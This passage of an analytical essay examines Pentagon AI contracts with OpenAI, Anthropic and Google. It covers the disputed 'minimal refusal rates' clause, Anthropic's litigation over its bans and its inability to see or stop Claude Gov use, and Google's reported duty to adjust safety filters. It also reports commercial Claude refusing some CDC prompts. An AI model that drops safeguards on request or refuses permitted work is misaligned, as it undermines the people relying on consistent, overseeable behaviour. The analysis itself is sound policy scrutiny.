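| Exemption | What it protects | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information on defence or foreign policy | Officials may not classify text merely to avoid embarrassment |
| 3 | Information that another statute shields from release | It reaches only what that statute covers |
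| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information obtained from a company | Terms that the two sides negotiated fit poorly, and terms the company has published are no longer confidential |
| 5 | Internal government deliberation, often including drafts | It probably does not reach a draft that the Pentagon sent to a company |

The government redacted the descriptions of OpenAI's added deliverables, citing what The Intercept summarises as military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Corporate confidentiality matches Exemption 4. Military secrecy is most likely Exemption 1, although the Pentagon can also withhold some military information under Exemption 3 if another statute protects it. An agency has to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt text, so requesters often receive a heading with the text below it blacked out.

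Other transaction agreements also have five years of protection for a company's confidential submissions, under section 4021 of Title 10 of the US Code. OpenAI's original award was one of these agreements. HigherGov's procurement data page for the award, *HQ08832590012*, lists it as a prototype other transaction, and the Pentagon's authority to make prototype agreements builds on section 4021. The five years start when the Pentagon receives the material, so a proposal that OpenAI submitted in May 2025 would stay protected until May 2030.

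The statute does not list the signed agreement, but agencies often borrow from the winning company's proposal when they describe the work. If a paragraph on model testing repeats technical details that OpenAI submitted in confidence, the Pentagon could argue that section 4021 covers that paragraph. That argument would be harder to make for a section on oversight, whose terms the parties presumably negotiated. The Intercept does not mention the Pentagon relying on section 4021, so this protection may have played no part in the redactions.

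The Pentagon has to explain its exemptions in court, and judges sometimes find its explanations inadequate. Mealey's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* reports one such ruling, on the department's response to a journalist who wanted information about its use of AI. After a ruling like that, a requester often gets a longer explanation before getting any text. Some requesters also get less than The Intercept did. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages of Redactions* describes a release about a generative AI company that the Air Force Research Laboratory had paid more than $100,000. The laboratory blacked out page after page and would not explain the purpose of the research.

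### The phrase "minimal refusal rates"

The most contested document in the release is a version of modification P00003 to OpenAI's agreement. It lists what OpenAI must deliver, including "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for national security problems that the legible text does not identify. It defines Mission Models as models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

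Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means a model with few or no safeguards. It could also mean something less alarming, that the model refuses fewer requests. Public chatbots turn down many questions that are routine for a soldier, such as those about explosives or malware, and a military buyer would reasonably want fewer of those refusals.

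Suppose Pentagon testers send the public model 1,000 realistic requests, of which 40 cross a red line. The model refuses 300, including all 40. A Mission Model that refuses only those 40 would cut refusals by 87 per cent and still block every request that crosses a red line. One that refuses only five requests would let through at least 35 that cross a red line. Either result could count as "minimal", because the legible text sets no number and makes no exception for the red lines.

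The phrase matters because OpenAI has presented its safety stack as the main protection in the deal and claims full discretion over it. A duty to keep refusals low would limit that discretion, even if OpenAI could still monitor use and run separate classifiers. The request also fits Hegseth's January memo.

On 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a separate form indicating that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. If the form refers to the released text, OpenAI agreed to the phrase three weeks before Altman announced the classified deal.

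The Intercept asked the Justice Department lawyer handling the lawsuit whether the document containing the phrase was part of the final agreement. The lawyer said it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'" and that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department. He said the department agreed to remove the wording after OpenAI objected.

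Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to Emil Michael, who had negotiated the deal, then said the confusion might be "stray voltage or wires crossing". He thought the document might be a draft but was not sure what it was or why the department had released it. He promised a full account of the error and said he would look into sharing the correct version, then stopped replying. Days later the Justice Department lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the "correct document" would follow, but gave no definite date.

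As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had. OpenAI has not released the full contract either.

### Which text did the parties sign?

Several facts suggest that the released P00003 was the signed version. The request excluded drafts, none of the released documents is marked as a draft, the parties signed a form for a modification with the same number, and the government's lawyer first confirmed the text.

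All of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The requesters excluded drafts, but a records officer may have pulled one anyway, and people often leave drafts unmarked. The lawyer's statement and the retraction were both probably based on what the Pentagon had said, so neither is likely to reflect first-hand knowledge of the signing.

The form of 6 February is the best evidence, but it does not show that the text is the final version. Government offices commonly record a modification on a short form with the new wording attached. Here the form and the text are separate documents, and the visible link between them is the modification number, P00003, which a draft and a final version can both carry.

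The denials also differ in scope. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, told The Intercept that the phrase is not in "any active" contract with OpenAI. That would be true even if the parties had signed a document containing the phrase on 6 February and replaced the phrase on 27 February. Evans's statement that OpenAI never agreed to such language is harder to reconcile with a signature, although someone could argue, with some strain, that a definition does not "require" anything. The Justice Department lawyer's last message is the most useful of the three because it concerns the released document itself.

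OpenAI's version is probably right. The company knows what it signed and made a specific denial on the record, and a court-ordered release could expose a lie. Records offices make mistakes, and the people who oversee FOIA work at the Pentagon don't negotiate AI contracts. The Department of War's report on the year to March 2026 places FOIA oversight under its Director of Administration and Management.

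Some doubt remains, partly because the mistake would have to be fairly large. The Intercept found the request for fewer refusals in two documents, both of which the government and OpenAI now call drafts. Agencies also normally consult a company before releasing its confidential business information. If the Pentagon did that here, OpenAI had a chance to point out the error before the release. The Intercept sued OpenAI in 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, but it disclosed that lawsuit and published links to both the P00003 text and the signed form.

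The parties could settle the matter by releasing one sentence, the definition of "OpenAI Mission Models" in the executed P00003. The Pentagon has already released the supposed draft of that sentence, so it would be hard to argue that the topic is secret. The Pentagon could also release the signed form and its attachment as a single file, with a sworn statement from the official who signed for the government. If the parties had published a cryptographic fingerprint (a short code computed from a file) at signing, it could have identified the right version.

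The draft shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused. If OpenAI is telling the truth, it objected and got its way on this point, which would be some evidence that the company had bargaining power. In that case, outsiders would have learned neither fact from a clean copy of the signed contract.

The Pentagon's explanation gives readers less reason to assume that the other released papers, including the modification of 27 February, are final. If it is correct, staff sent out unmarked drafts in response to a request for executed documents, and the Pentagon's lawyer then vouched for one of them.

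### A heading above a black box

The Intercept identifies the 27 February document as the agreement that put OpenAI's services on classified networks. Its legible parts include the clause that allows embedded OpenAI engineers to work in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field like cyber. This goes further than OpenAI's public description of engineers "helping the government" but does not contradict it. The Intercept's reports on the release do not mention finding the surveillance and weapons clauses that OpenAI had published, so outsiders still depend on the company for that wording.

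Only the heading of the document's "System Oversight" section is legible. This shows that the drafters gave oversight its own section and that the government considers the contents exempt from disclosure. If this is the signed version, the agreement has terms on what the parties called system oversight, which modestly supports OpenAI's claim that the deal has protections beyond the published clauses.

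Neither the heading nor the length of the redaction shows who oversees whom. The section might let OpenAI read usage logs and suspend an account after a suspected breach, which would give it a way to detect violations of the red lines and enforce them. It might instead give the Pentagon sole responsibility for supervising the system and bar OpenAI from seeing any classified use, which would leave detection and enforcement to the Pentagon. It could also be a technical section about outages and error reports.

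The government may have good reason to withhold technical details of any monitoring. But it could probably separate those details from the sentence on which party may inspect use and what that party may do about a breach. Without making the section public, a judge could examine whether the two can be separated.

The task on testing Mission Models has the same problem. The 27 February document shows its heading, but the government redacted everything below it, whereas the released P00003 shows the text. The final wording may include sensitive details that the draft lacked, or the Pentagon may have redacted the two documents inconsistently, perhaps because it processed one of them by mistake. The heading doesn't establish that the redacted text still includes "minimal refusal rates". It does suggest that the parties kept the idea of a separate set of models for national security work, which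 may refuse different things from the public ChatGPT.

### Google, xAI and the wording of 2 March

None of the released papers on Google or xAI has a "System Oversight" section, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI negotiated an oversight arrangement and its rivals did not. The OpenAI section appears in a contract for classified networks. When The Intercept published its findings in September, it was still waiting for the government to produce the equivalent documents for the other companies.

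*Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reported that the department announced new deals on 1 May with companies including Google and SpaceX. Google's earlier prototype papers would probably look the same whether or not its classified agreement has a detailed oversight section, so the missing heading is little evidence either way. Even with a full release, a reader who searched only for that heading might miss similar terms under another title. For now, what outsiders know about Google's classified terms comes from an anonymous source.

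No released record is known to contain the surveillance wording that OpenAI announced on 2 March, because the latest OpenAI document that The Intercept describes dates from 27 February. Axios reported that the wording was still unsigned when OpenAI published it. The records therefore neither confirm nor refute OpenAI's statement that the wording became part of the agreement.

HigherGov's procurement data show that the record for OpenAI's agreement was last changed on 31 March 2026. The agreement's end date has moved from June 2026 to June 2027, and its potential value has risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The Pentagon had announced a ceiling of $200 million. So the agreement has changed since the award. The March date is consistent with a formal signing of the new surveillance terms, but equally consistent with a clerical correction to the record, and the data include no contract language.

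Even this limited check is becoming harder. Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that other transaction agreements do not have to appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site. The more detailed federal procurement database used to list them, but the Trump administration has begun phasing out anonymous access to it.

Someone could file a new FOIA request for every modification to agreement HQ0883-25-9-0012 signed after 27 February, with each signed form attached to its text. The search for the earlier request may not have covered these modifications, since agencies generally look only for records that exist when they start searching. If the March wording is in a signed modification, the Pentagon would have little reason to redact it, because OpenAI has already published it in full.

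## Anthropic and the Pentagon: contract terms established in court

Outsiders still cannot be sure which text OpenAI and the Pentagon signed. They know more about some of Anthropic's terms because Anthropic sued, and both sides had to make sworn statements that the other side's lawyers could attack. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. A court can grant summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, when the parties do not genuinely dispute the facts that matter. Lin therefore began with about 16 pages of facts that she treated as undisputed except where she noted otherwise. Several concern what Anthropic's military terms prohibited and whether the company could enforce them.

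### The dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". A few months later, Hegseth's January memo made that demand general. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

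Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. The government did not dispute her account. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

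Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two separate statutes.

### What the military policy barred

As of January 2026, the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted a usage policy that was looser than Anthropic's commercial policy. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But Lin found that it had always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

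The two bans existed and were in force well before the public quarrel, as Anthropic's chief science officer stated in a sworn declaration. The government did not contest the declaration and had little reason to, since its own case depended on the bans being real. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation, in which he complained of terms that "would constrain the DoW [Department of War] beyond what is in the law". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, later ruled against Anthropic but described the same two bans. The court's description is only slight further evidence, because the judges were probably working from much the same filings.

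Michael's complaint is also evidence that Anthropic's restrictions went further than the law, a point on which both sides agreed. Amodei had told Michael as much by email, arguing that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". OpenAI's published weapons clause, by contrast, applies only where some other rule already requires human control. Outsiders could not have learned of this difference from the two companies' announced red lines, which were nearly identical.

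However, Lin only summarised the bans, without quoting the policy or defining "mass surveillance" or "lethal autonomous warfare". In the earlier example, an Army command wanted to analyse location data from phones along a strip of the border. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that is "mass" surveillance, and nothing in Lin's order would settle it. The ban evidently did not cover surveillance of foreigners at all.

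It is also unclear how the bans applied to the Pentagon's own staff. Lin wrote that the platform partners had agreed to the policy, and Michael referred to the terms of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". At least some of the military's use therefore went through integrators, but Lin did not say whether their contracts with the government repeated the bans. She also did not describe the restrictions in Anthropic's direct July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon.

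### What Anthropic could see and stop

Anthropic has three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Claude Gov had only some of them, and in a weaker form.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably | Lin did not describe it separately |
| Monitoring | Software detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and can sometimes intervene | Software records a risk score for prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
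| Usage policy | The full list of restrictions | A shorter list, with the two bans |

Lin called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and had no "direct visibility" into how the Pentagon used the model. It could not read the prompts, and it could not alter or shut down the model once it was running on the department's systems. Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model the way software companies update ordinary programs. It has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

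If the Army command had given its location file to Claude Gov, the monitoring software might have recorded a high risk score. But the software could not have blocked the request, and Anthropic would have received no alert. The score would have stayed in a log that the company could not open.

Even so, the risk scores may be the most useful detail in the order for anyone who wants to check the bans. Lin did not say who can read them, but presumably the system's operator can. An inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances could ask to read every prompt above a certain score. This could miss a surveillance programme split into many small requests, which might produce only low scores, and Lin did not say how long anyone keeps the log. But the request would be specific, and officials could not reply that no such records had ever existed.

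The model might also have refused some tasks because of its training. Lin did not say whether Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to refuse the two banned uses. The only documented refusals came from the commercial version of Claude, which declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, but the government's lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly against the company. Agency staff noticed these refusals and complained, but a ban that exists only in a contract, with no technical control to enforce it, can fail without anyone noticing.

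Outsiders have good reason to trust the finding that Anthropic could not see into the Pentagon's systems, even though the company had an interest in saying so in court, where the government had accused it of being able to sabotage its own product. The Pentagon ran the systems and had every reason to prove Anthropic wrong. In his memo, Michael had warned of "backdoors" and of a company that might disable Claude in the middle of a war. He made a similar claim in a sworn declaration on 17 March but left it out of a second declaration a week later. By the summer the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". The government had better access to the facts than Anthropic did, so its decision to abandon the claim under questioning is strong evidence against it.

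MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* reports that Anthropic took the same position in the appeals court. This was awkward for Anthropic because it had built much of its public standing on the two bans and was now admitting that it could not tell whether the Pentagon obeyed them. The admission also makes one of OpenAI's claims more plausible. If OpenAI's classifiers work on classified networks as the company describes, its deal has a safeguard that Anthropic's lacked.

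Ending the contract would also have had less effect than ending a cloud service, where the vendor can usually cut off the customer. Anthropic could have withheld its next model, but the copy already on the Pentagon's systems would have kept running until the department or a contractor removed it.

### Venezuela, Iran and the uses outside the bans

Axios reported in February 2026 that the military had used Claude in the US intervention in Venezuela. Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that the military had confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran war and had said that humans make the final decisions. "Advanced AI tools" could mean Claude, a rival's model or both, so this is less direct evidence that the military used Claude.

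In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei about a strike that hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Amnesty International called it an unlawful US attack and counted 156 dead, 120 of them children. Amodei replied that he did not know whether the military had used Claude, and Lin's findings make that believable. Amodei added that if the military had used it, this would not have broken the company's red lines.

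Outsiders can learn more about the weapons ban from the second answer. Apparently, a model can help find or rank targets without breaching the ban, as long as a person decides to attack. If so, neither ban would cover the most serious military use publicly linked to Claude, however well Anthropic enforced them. Amodei did not know what had happened, so he was presumably relying on the military's general assurance that people make the final decisions. If an officer had approved a list of targets without reading it, Anthropic would have had no way to find out.

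Court papers describe one occasion when someone at Anthropic did ask about a particular use. Michael complained in his memo that the company's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. He later explained that an executive, whom he did not name, had made a comment to a firm that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. Lin noted that the government's record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the legality or morality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic had taken to stop the use. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection.

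Michael considered the use "clearly permitted" by the contract, and he may well have been right. Still, the episode is discouraging for anyone who hopes that vendors will police their own terms. A company that cannot see its customer's prompts has to ask somebody how its product is being used. Here an executive asked, or at least commented, and the Pentagon then cited the comment as evidence that the company was a threat to national security, which will probably lead other vendors to ask less.

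Neither court has examined whether the Pentagon kept to the bans while they were in force, because Anthropic did not allege a breach.

### The negotiating drafts

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Lin quoted none of the draft clauses, but she cited the first 46 pages of the administrative record as her source for the exchange. The government filed the whole record on the court's public docket, so readers can study the drafts without a FOIA request. The drafts should be read with the same caution as OpenAI's disputed P00003.

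According to Lin's summary of the main arguments, Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He was also concerned that, when used for surveillance, the model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He explained the company's proposed limits in a long email on 15 January, saying they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, "not second-guessing" the department's military expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases".

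Michael and Lin describe one of Anthropic's proposals differently. According to Michael's second declaration, the company's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call them "in real time" if it wanted an exception to a red line. Michael saw this as a demand for a role in approving operations. Lin saw it as an offer to make the bans more flexible, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Both descriptions can be true, because an exception helps the customer, but if only the vendor can grant it, a commander has to wait for the vendor's approval.

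On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft. He wrote that his lawyers had reviewed it and that "I think we are very close here." Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's memo of two days earlier, which called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. The email suggests that the Pentagon could have accepted some wording on the disputed subjects. Outsiders need the text of that draft to tell which side had changed its position, and by how much.

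### Did the fight show that the clauses mattered?

Anthropic fought hard over the contract's wording, which suggests fairly strongly that the wording was not empty. Hegseth had spelled out the penalties two days before Amodei refused. The company later estimated that it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers if the government's measures stood, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. One partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns.

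The refusal could also win over customers and staff who distrust military AI, and Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for public relations. The government pointed to reports that the company's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because she had already blocked the penalties by then. Anthropic probably believed that the two bans were worth a large loss, because a company that wanted them only for show could have accepted weaker wording in private while still defending its red lines in public.

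The same inference works less well for the Pentagon. The department has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Perhaps that was untrue, and officials wanted to keep a use they would not admit to. But a buyer may also resist a ban on something it has no plans to do. Its lawyers may worry about borderline cases, or its leaders may fear that every other vendor will ask for its own list of banned uses. Hegseth objected to who decides, accusing Anthropic in his announcement of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

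Several facts support the view that the two sides were mainly contesting a principle. The bans had been in force for two years, and in that time the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and recorded no supply-chain concern. Nobody has produced an example of an operation the bans prevented. The department also accepted the same two red lines from OpenAI, in clauses that deferred to the government's own rules. Anthropic described its own position as a matter of principle, and its chief science officer stated that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

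Anthropic and the Pentagon both believed that Anthropic's wording would forbid some lawful uses, but they disagreed on principle about whether a vendor should be able to do that. Their dispute is good evidence that the clauses had legal content, but poor evidence that the clauses had ever changed what the military did.

The severity of the punishment is even harder to interpret, because the courts disagree about what the government was punishing. Lin concluded that officials had acted mainly because Anthropic criticised them in public. She thought it plausible that they would have quietly made a deal after making an example of the company. If she is right, the penalties mostly reflect anger at the publicity. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) notes that the D.C. Circuit attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract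 terms, not to its speech. On that account, the penalties are better evidence of how much the clauses mattered to the Pentagon.

### The government's case

The government's argument rests on Michael's objection to a private company controlling the military's rules, and does not depend on the government secretly wanting to build autonomous weapons or watch Americans. Even a restriction that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce might have given it some control. For example, a commander under drone attack might want Claude to direct a defensive system without waiting for a person to approve each shot. If a contractor's lawyer thinks the policy forbids this, the contractor may refuse to configure the system, even though nobody at Anthropic has touched it. Michael's account of the proposed phone calls makes such a delay easy to imagine.

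The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. According to the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it argued that a vendor able to "withhold, alter, or condition access" to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. The government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic might build its moral views into the next version of its model before delivery, and that the department might not notice.

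Two of the three appeals judges seemed receptive to the government's argument when they heard the case in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas worrying that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". These are fair descriptions of large language models, including the ones that replaced Claude. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's, so its remaining objection was that it didn't trust Anthropic.

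That might be a good reason to change suppliers, as Lin said in March when she temporarily blocked the government's measures. She wrote in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* that it was "the Department of War's prerogative to decide what AI product it uses", and that Anthropic agreed. She also declined to decide whether the company or the department should judge which uses of AI are safe. But the government had gone much further than changing suppliers. It had barred agencies with no military role from using Claude, and had tried to stop defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Its lawyers eventually conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors.

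### The appeals

In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process. She also ruled that the designation under section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code was unlawful. That statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it to cover covert acts, not open disagreement about contract terms. She rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The government had already appealed her March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

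The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the Pentagon's other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and in April declined to suspend it while the case continued. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the government. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a national-security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, dissented.

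The two rulings concern different statutes, so the second does not simply cancel the first. But the Pentagon needed only one valid designation to keep Claude out of its supply chain. In September it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from Maven.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges were wrong to rely on a dictionary for key parts of their reading when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive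 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree to rehear this one too. The case was still open in mid-November, when Clearinghouse last updated its record.

If the panel's ruling stands, it will probably also make contract safeguards rarer. A vendor that insists on a limit the Pentagon dislikes now risks losing its place in the whole defence supply chain, when before it might have lost one sale. Outsiders would learn less as well. They know about the risk scores and the missing visibility because the Pentagon imposed penalties that gave Anthropic grounds to sue. If the Pentagon had quietly let the contract lapse, Anthropic would have had little to sue over.

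In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA began deploying Mythos, a newer model that Anthropic had introduced for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI says its own deal excludes the NSA. Lin did not say what terms govern the agency's use of Mythos, or whether they include the ban on mass surveillance of Americans.

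## Google and the Pentagon: terms known from an anonymous source

Anthropic's terms became public because the company refused the Pentagon's demand and then sued. Google accepted the demand, so no court has had reason to examine its agreement, and neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the text. Most of what outsiders know about the wording comes from a single unnamed source, cited on 28 April 2026 by The Information, a technology news site. The source described the terms on which the Pentagon could use Google's Gemini models on classified networks. Reuters repeated the terms the same day, in a report that ran in The Jerusalem Post, but said it could not verify them.

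### What the two sides confirmed

Google confirmed the deal but not its terms. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended its Pentagon contract and would provide API access, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) puts the signing at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April. In a longer statement, Google added that it was supplying its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure", on industry-standard terms. It did not quote those terms or dispute the leaked ones.

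A Pentagon official in Emil Michael's office confirmed that the agreement includes the "lawful use" language, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a source who confirmed the same. The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is 'proud' of Pentagon AI contract* describes three of the four terms, citing people familiar with them.

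| Term reported by The Information | Separate support |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose" | A Pentagon official; sources of Axios and the Financial Times |
| The system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Sources of the Financial Times, for the words "not intended for" |
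| Google has no right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions | Sources of the Financial Times |
| Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request | None |

It isn't clear which contract Google amended. The Financial Times describes the deal as an extension of the $200 million contract from July 2025, but in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Google's spokesperson calls it an extension of an agreement from November. Anyone filing a FOIA request for the text would be wise to ask for amendments to both.

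### "Should not" and "shall not"

Contract drafters normally write "shall not" or "will not" to create a duty. If the Pentagon had promised that it shall not use Gemini for mass surveillance and then did so, it would have broken the contract, and Google could seek whatever remedy the agreement allows. "Should not" usually expresses a recommendation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that the phrase "imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon", as Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports. On his reading, these uses would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract. "Not intended for" adds little, just as an owner who drills concrete breaks no promise when the drill's manual says it is not intended for that use.

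Google could reply that the clause opens with "the parties agree", so the Pentagon has agreed to the statement too, and a court might hesitate to treat agreed words as meaningless. The words could help to settle an ambiguity elsewhere in the contract, such as whether Google has to build a tool specifically for surveillance. But a firm ban was easy to write. OpenAI's published clauses say "will not" and "shall not", and Google's lawyers could read them on OpenAI's website, so "should" is unlikely to have been an oversight.

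Apart from the word "should", Google's weapons wording is stricter than OpenAI's, because it applies whether or not another rule requires human control and it explicitly covers target selection. Google may have wanted stronger terms than it got. Before the signing, The Information reported that the company had proposed language "to prevent" both uses. Outsiders can't tell whether Google asked for "shall not" and was refused, or offered "should not" from the start.

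### Does the oversight condition cover surveillance?

The clause mentions surveillance, then weapons, and ends with "without appropriate human oversight and control". The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* applies that ending only to weapons, which would make all domestic mass surveillance unwelcome. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* applies it to both, which would make such surveillance acceptable with appropriate human oversight and control.

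The grammar permits either reading. The first seems more natural, because arguments about autonomous weapons center on human control, while people who object to mass surveillance mostly object to it happening at all. A Pentagon lawyer would have good reason to prefer the second, in which the oversight condition also covers surveillance. Under that reading, the Army command that wants to rank phone owners along the Mexican border by their likely links to smugglers could assign an officer to check the ranked list and then say that the work has human oversight.

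The reported text also does not define "appropriate". According to The Decoder, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center said that appropriate oversight does not necessarily require a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses the same word, which the government has called flexible in that context.

### What the no-veto term removes

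A supplier without a veto can still have a binding restriction. If Google's contract said "shall not", the company could not stop an operation, but it could claim a breach afterwards and perhaps end the agreement. The no-veto term is damaging when combined with "should not", because Google then cannot claim a breach either. It has only a record that both sides disapproved of certain uses, which might embarrass the Pentagon if it became public.

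The term, which looks like a response to the quarrel with Anthropic, mentions only "lawful" decisions, so in theory Google keeps some say over unlawful ones, though not much. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a post by a former CIA lawyer, argues that a customer limited to lawful purposes does not breach the contract by doing something only arguably illegal. The lawyer writes that very little in national security is clearly illegal, because courts have decided so few cases, and that a challenger may struggle even to get a hearing. The post is about OpenAI's terms, but its argument applies equally well to Google's.

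The same lawyer thinks companies should instead ask for procedural rights, above all the right to review new uses and to withdraw the product from bad ones. The leaked wording seems to exclude review if that means approval. It may allow withdrawal, since a company that stops supplying a product has not vetoed anyone's decision. If Google withdrew mid-operation, the Pentagon would probably dispute this reading, and the White House's June memorandum would support the Pentagon's position.

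### The duty to adjust safety settings

Google's technical controls might have made up for the weak wording, but Google reportedly must help adjust them, which makes this less likely. Bullock concluded that Google "appears" to be obligated to remove any safeguard that prevents the Pentagon from doing something lawful.

He was right to hedge, because the press has published only a paraphrase of this term. Helping to adjust a filter could mean relaxing one that blocks questions about explosives, which most people would expect a military customer to need, or retraining the model to stop refusing anything lawful. The contract may also let Google decline some adjustments. Still, Google plausibly has some duty to help. In February, Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, told colleagues about reports that Google had already removed some restrictions for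 the Pentagon's unclassified work. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) reproduces his message.

OpenAI, by contrast, claims "full discretion" over its safety stack. Partly for this reason, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence in an interview for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). He is probably right, but the evidence is uneven because OpenAI chose its own excerpts to reassure critics, while someone outside Google's press office chose Google's. Bullock told Nolan that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine the company's assurances too.

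### Google's defence

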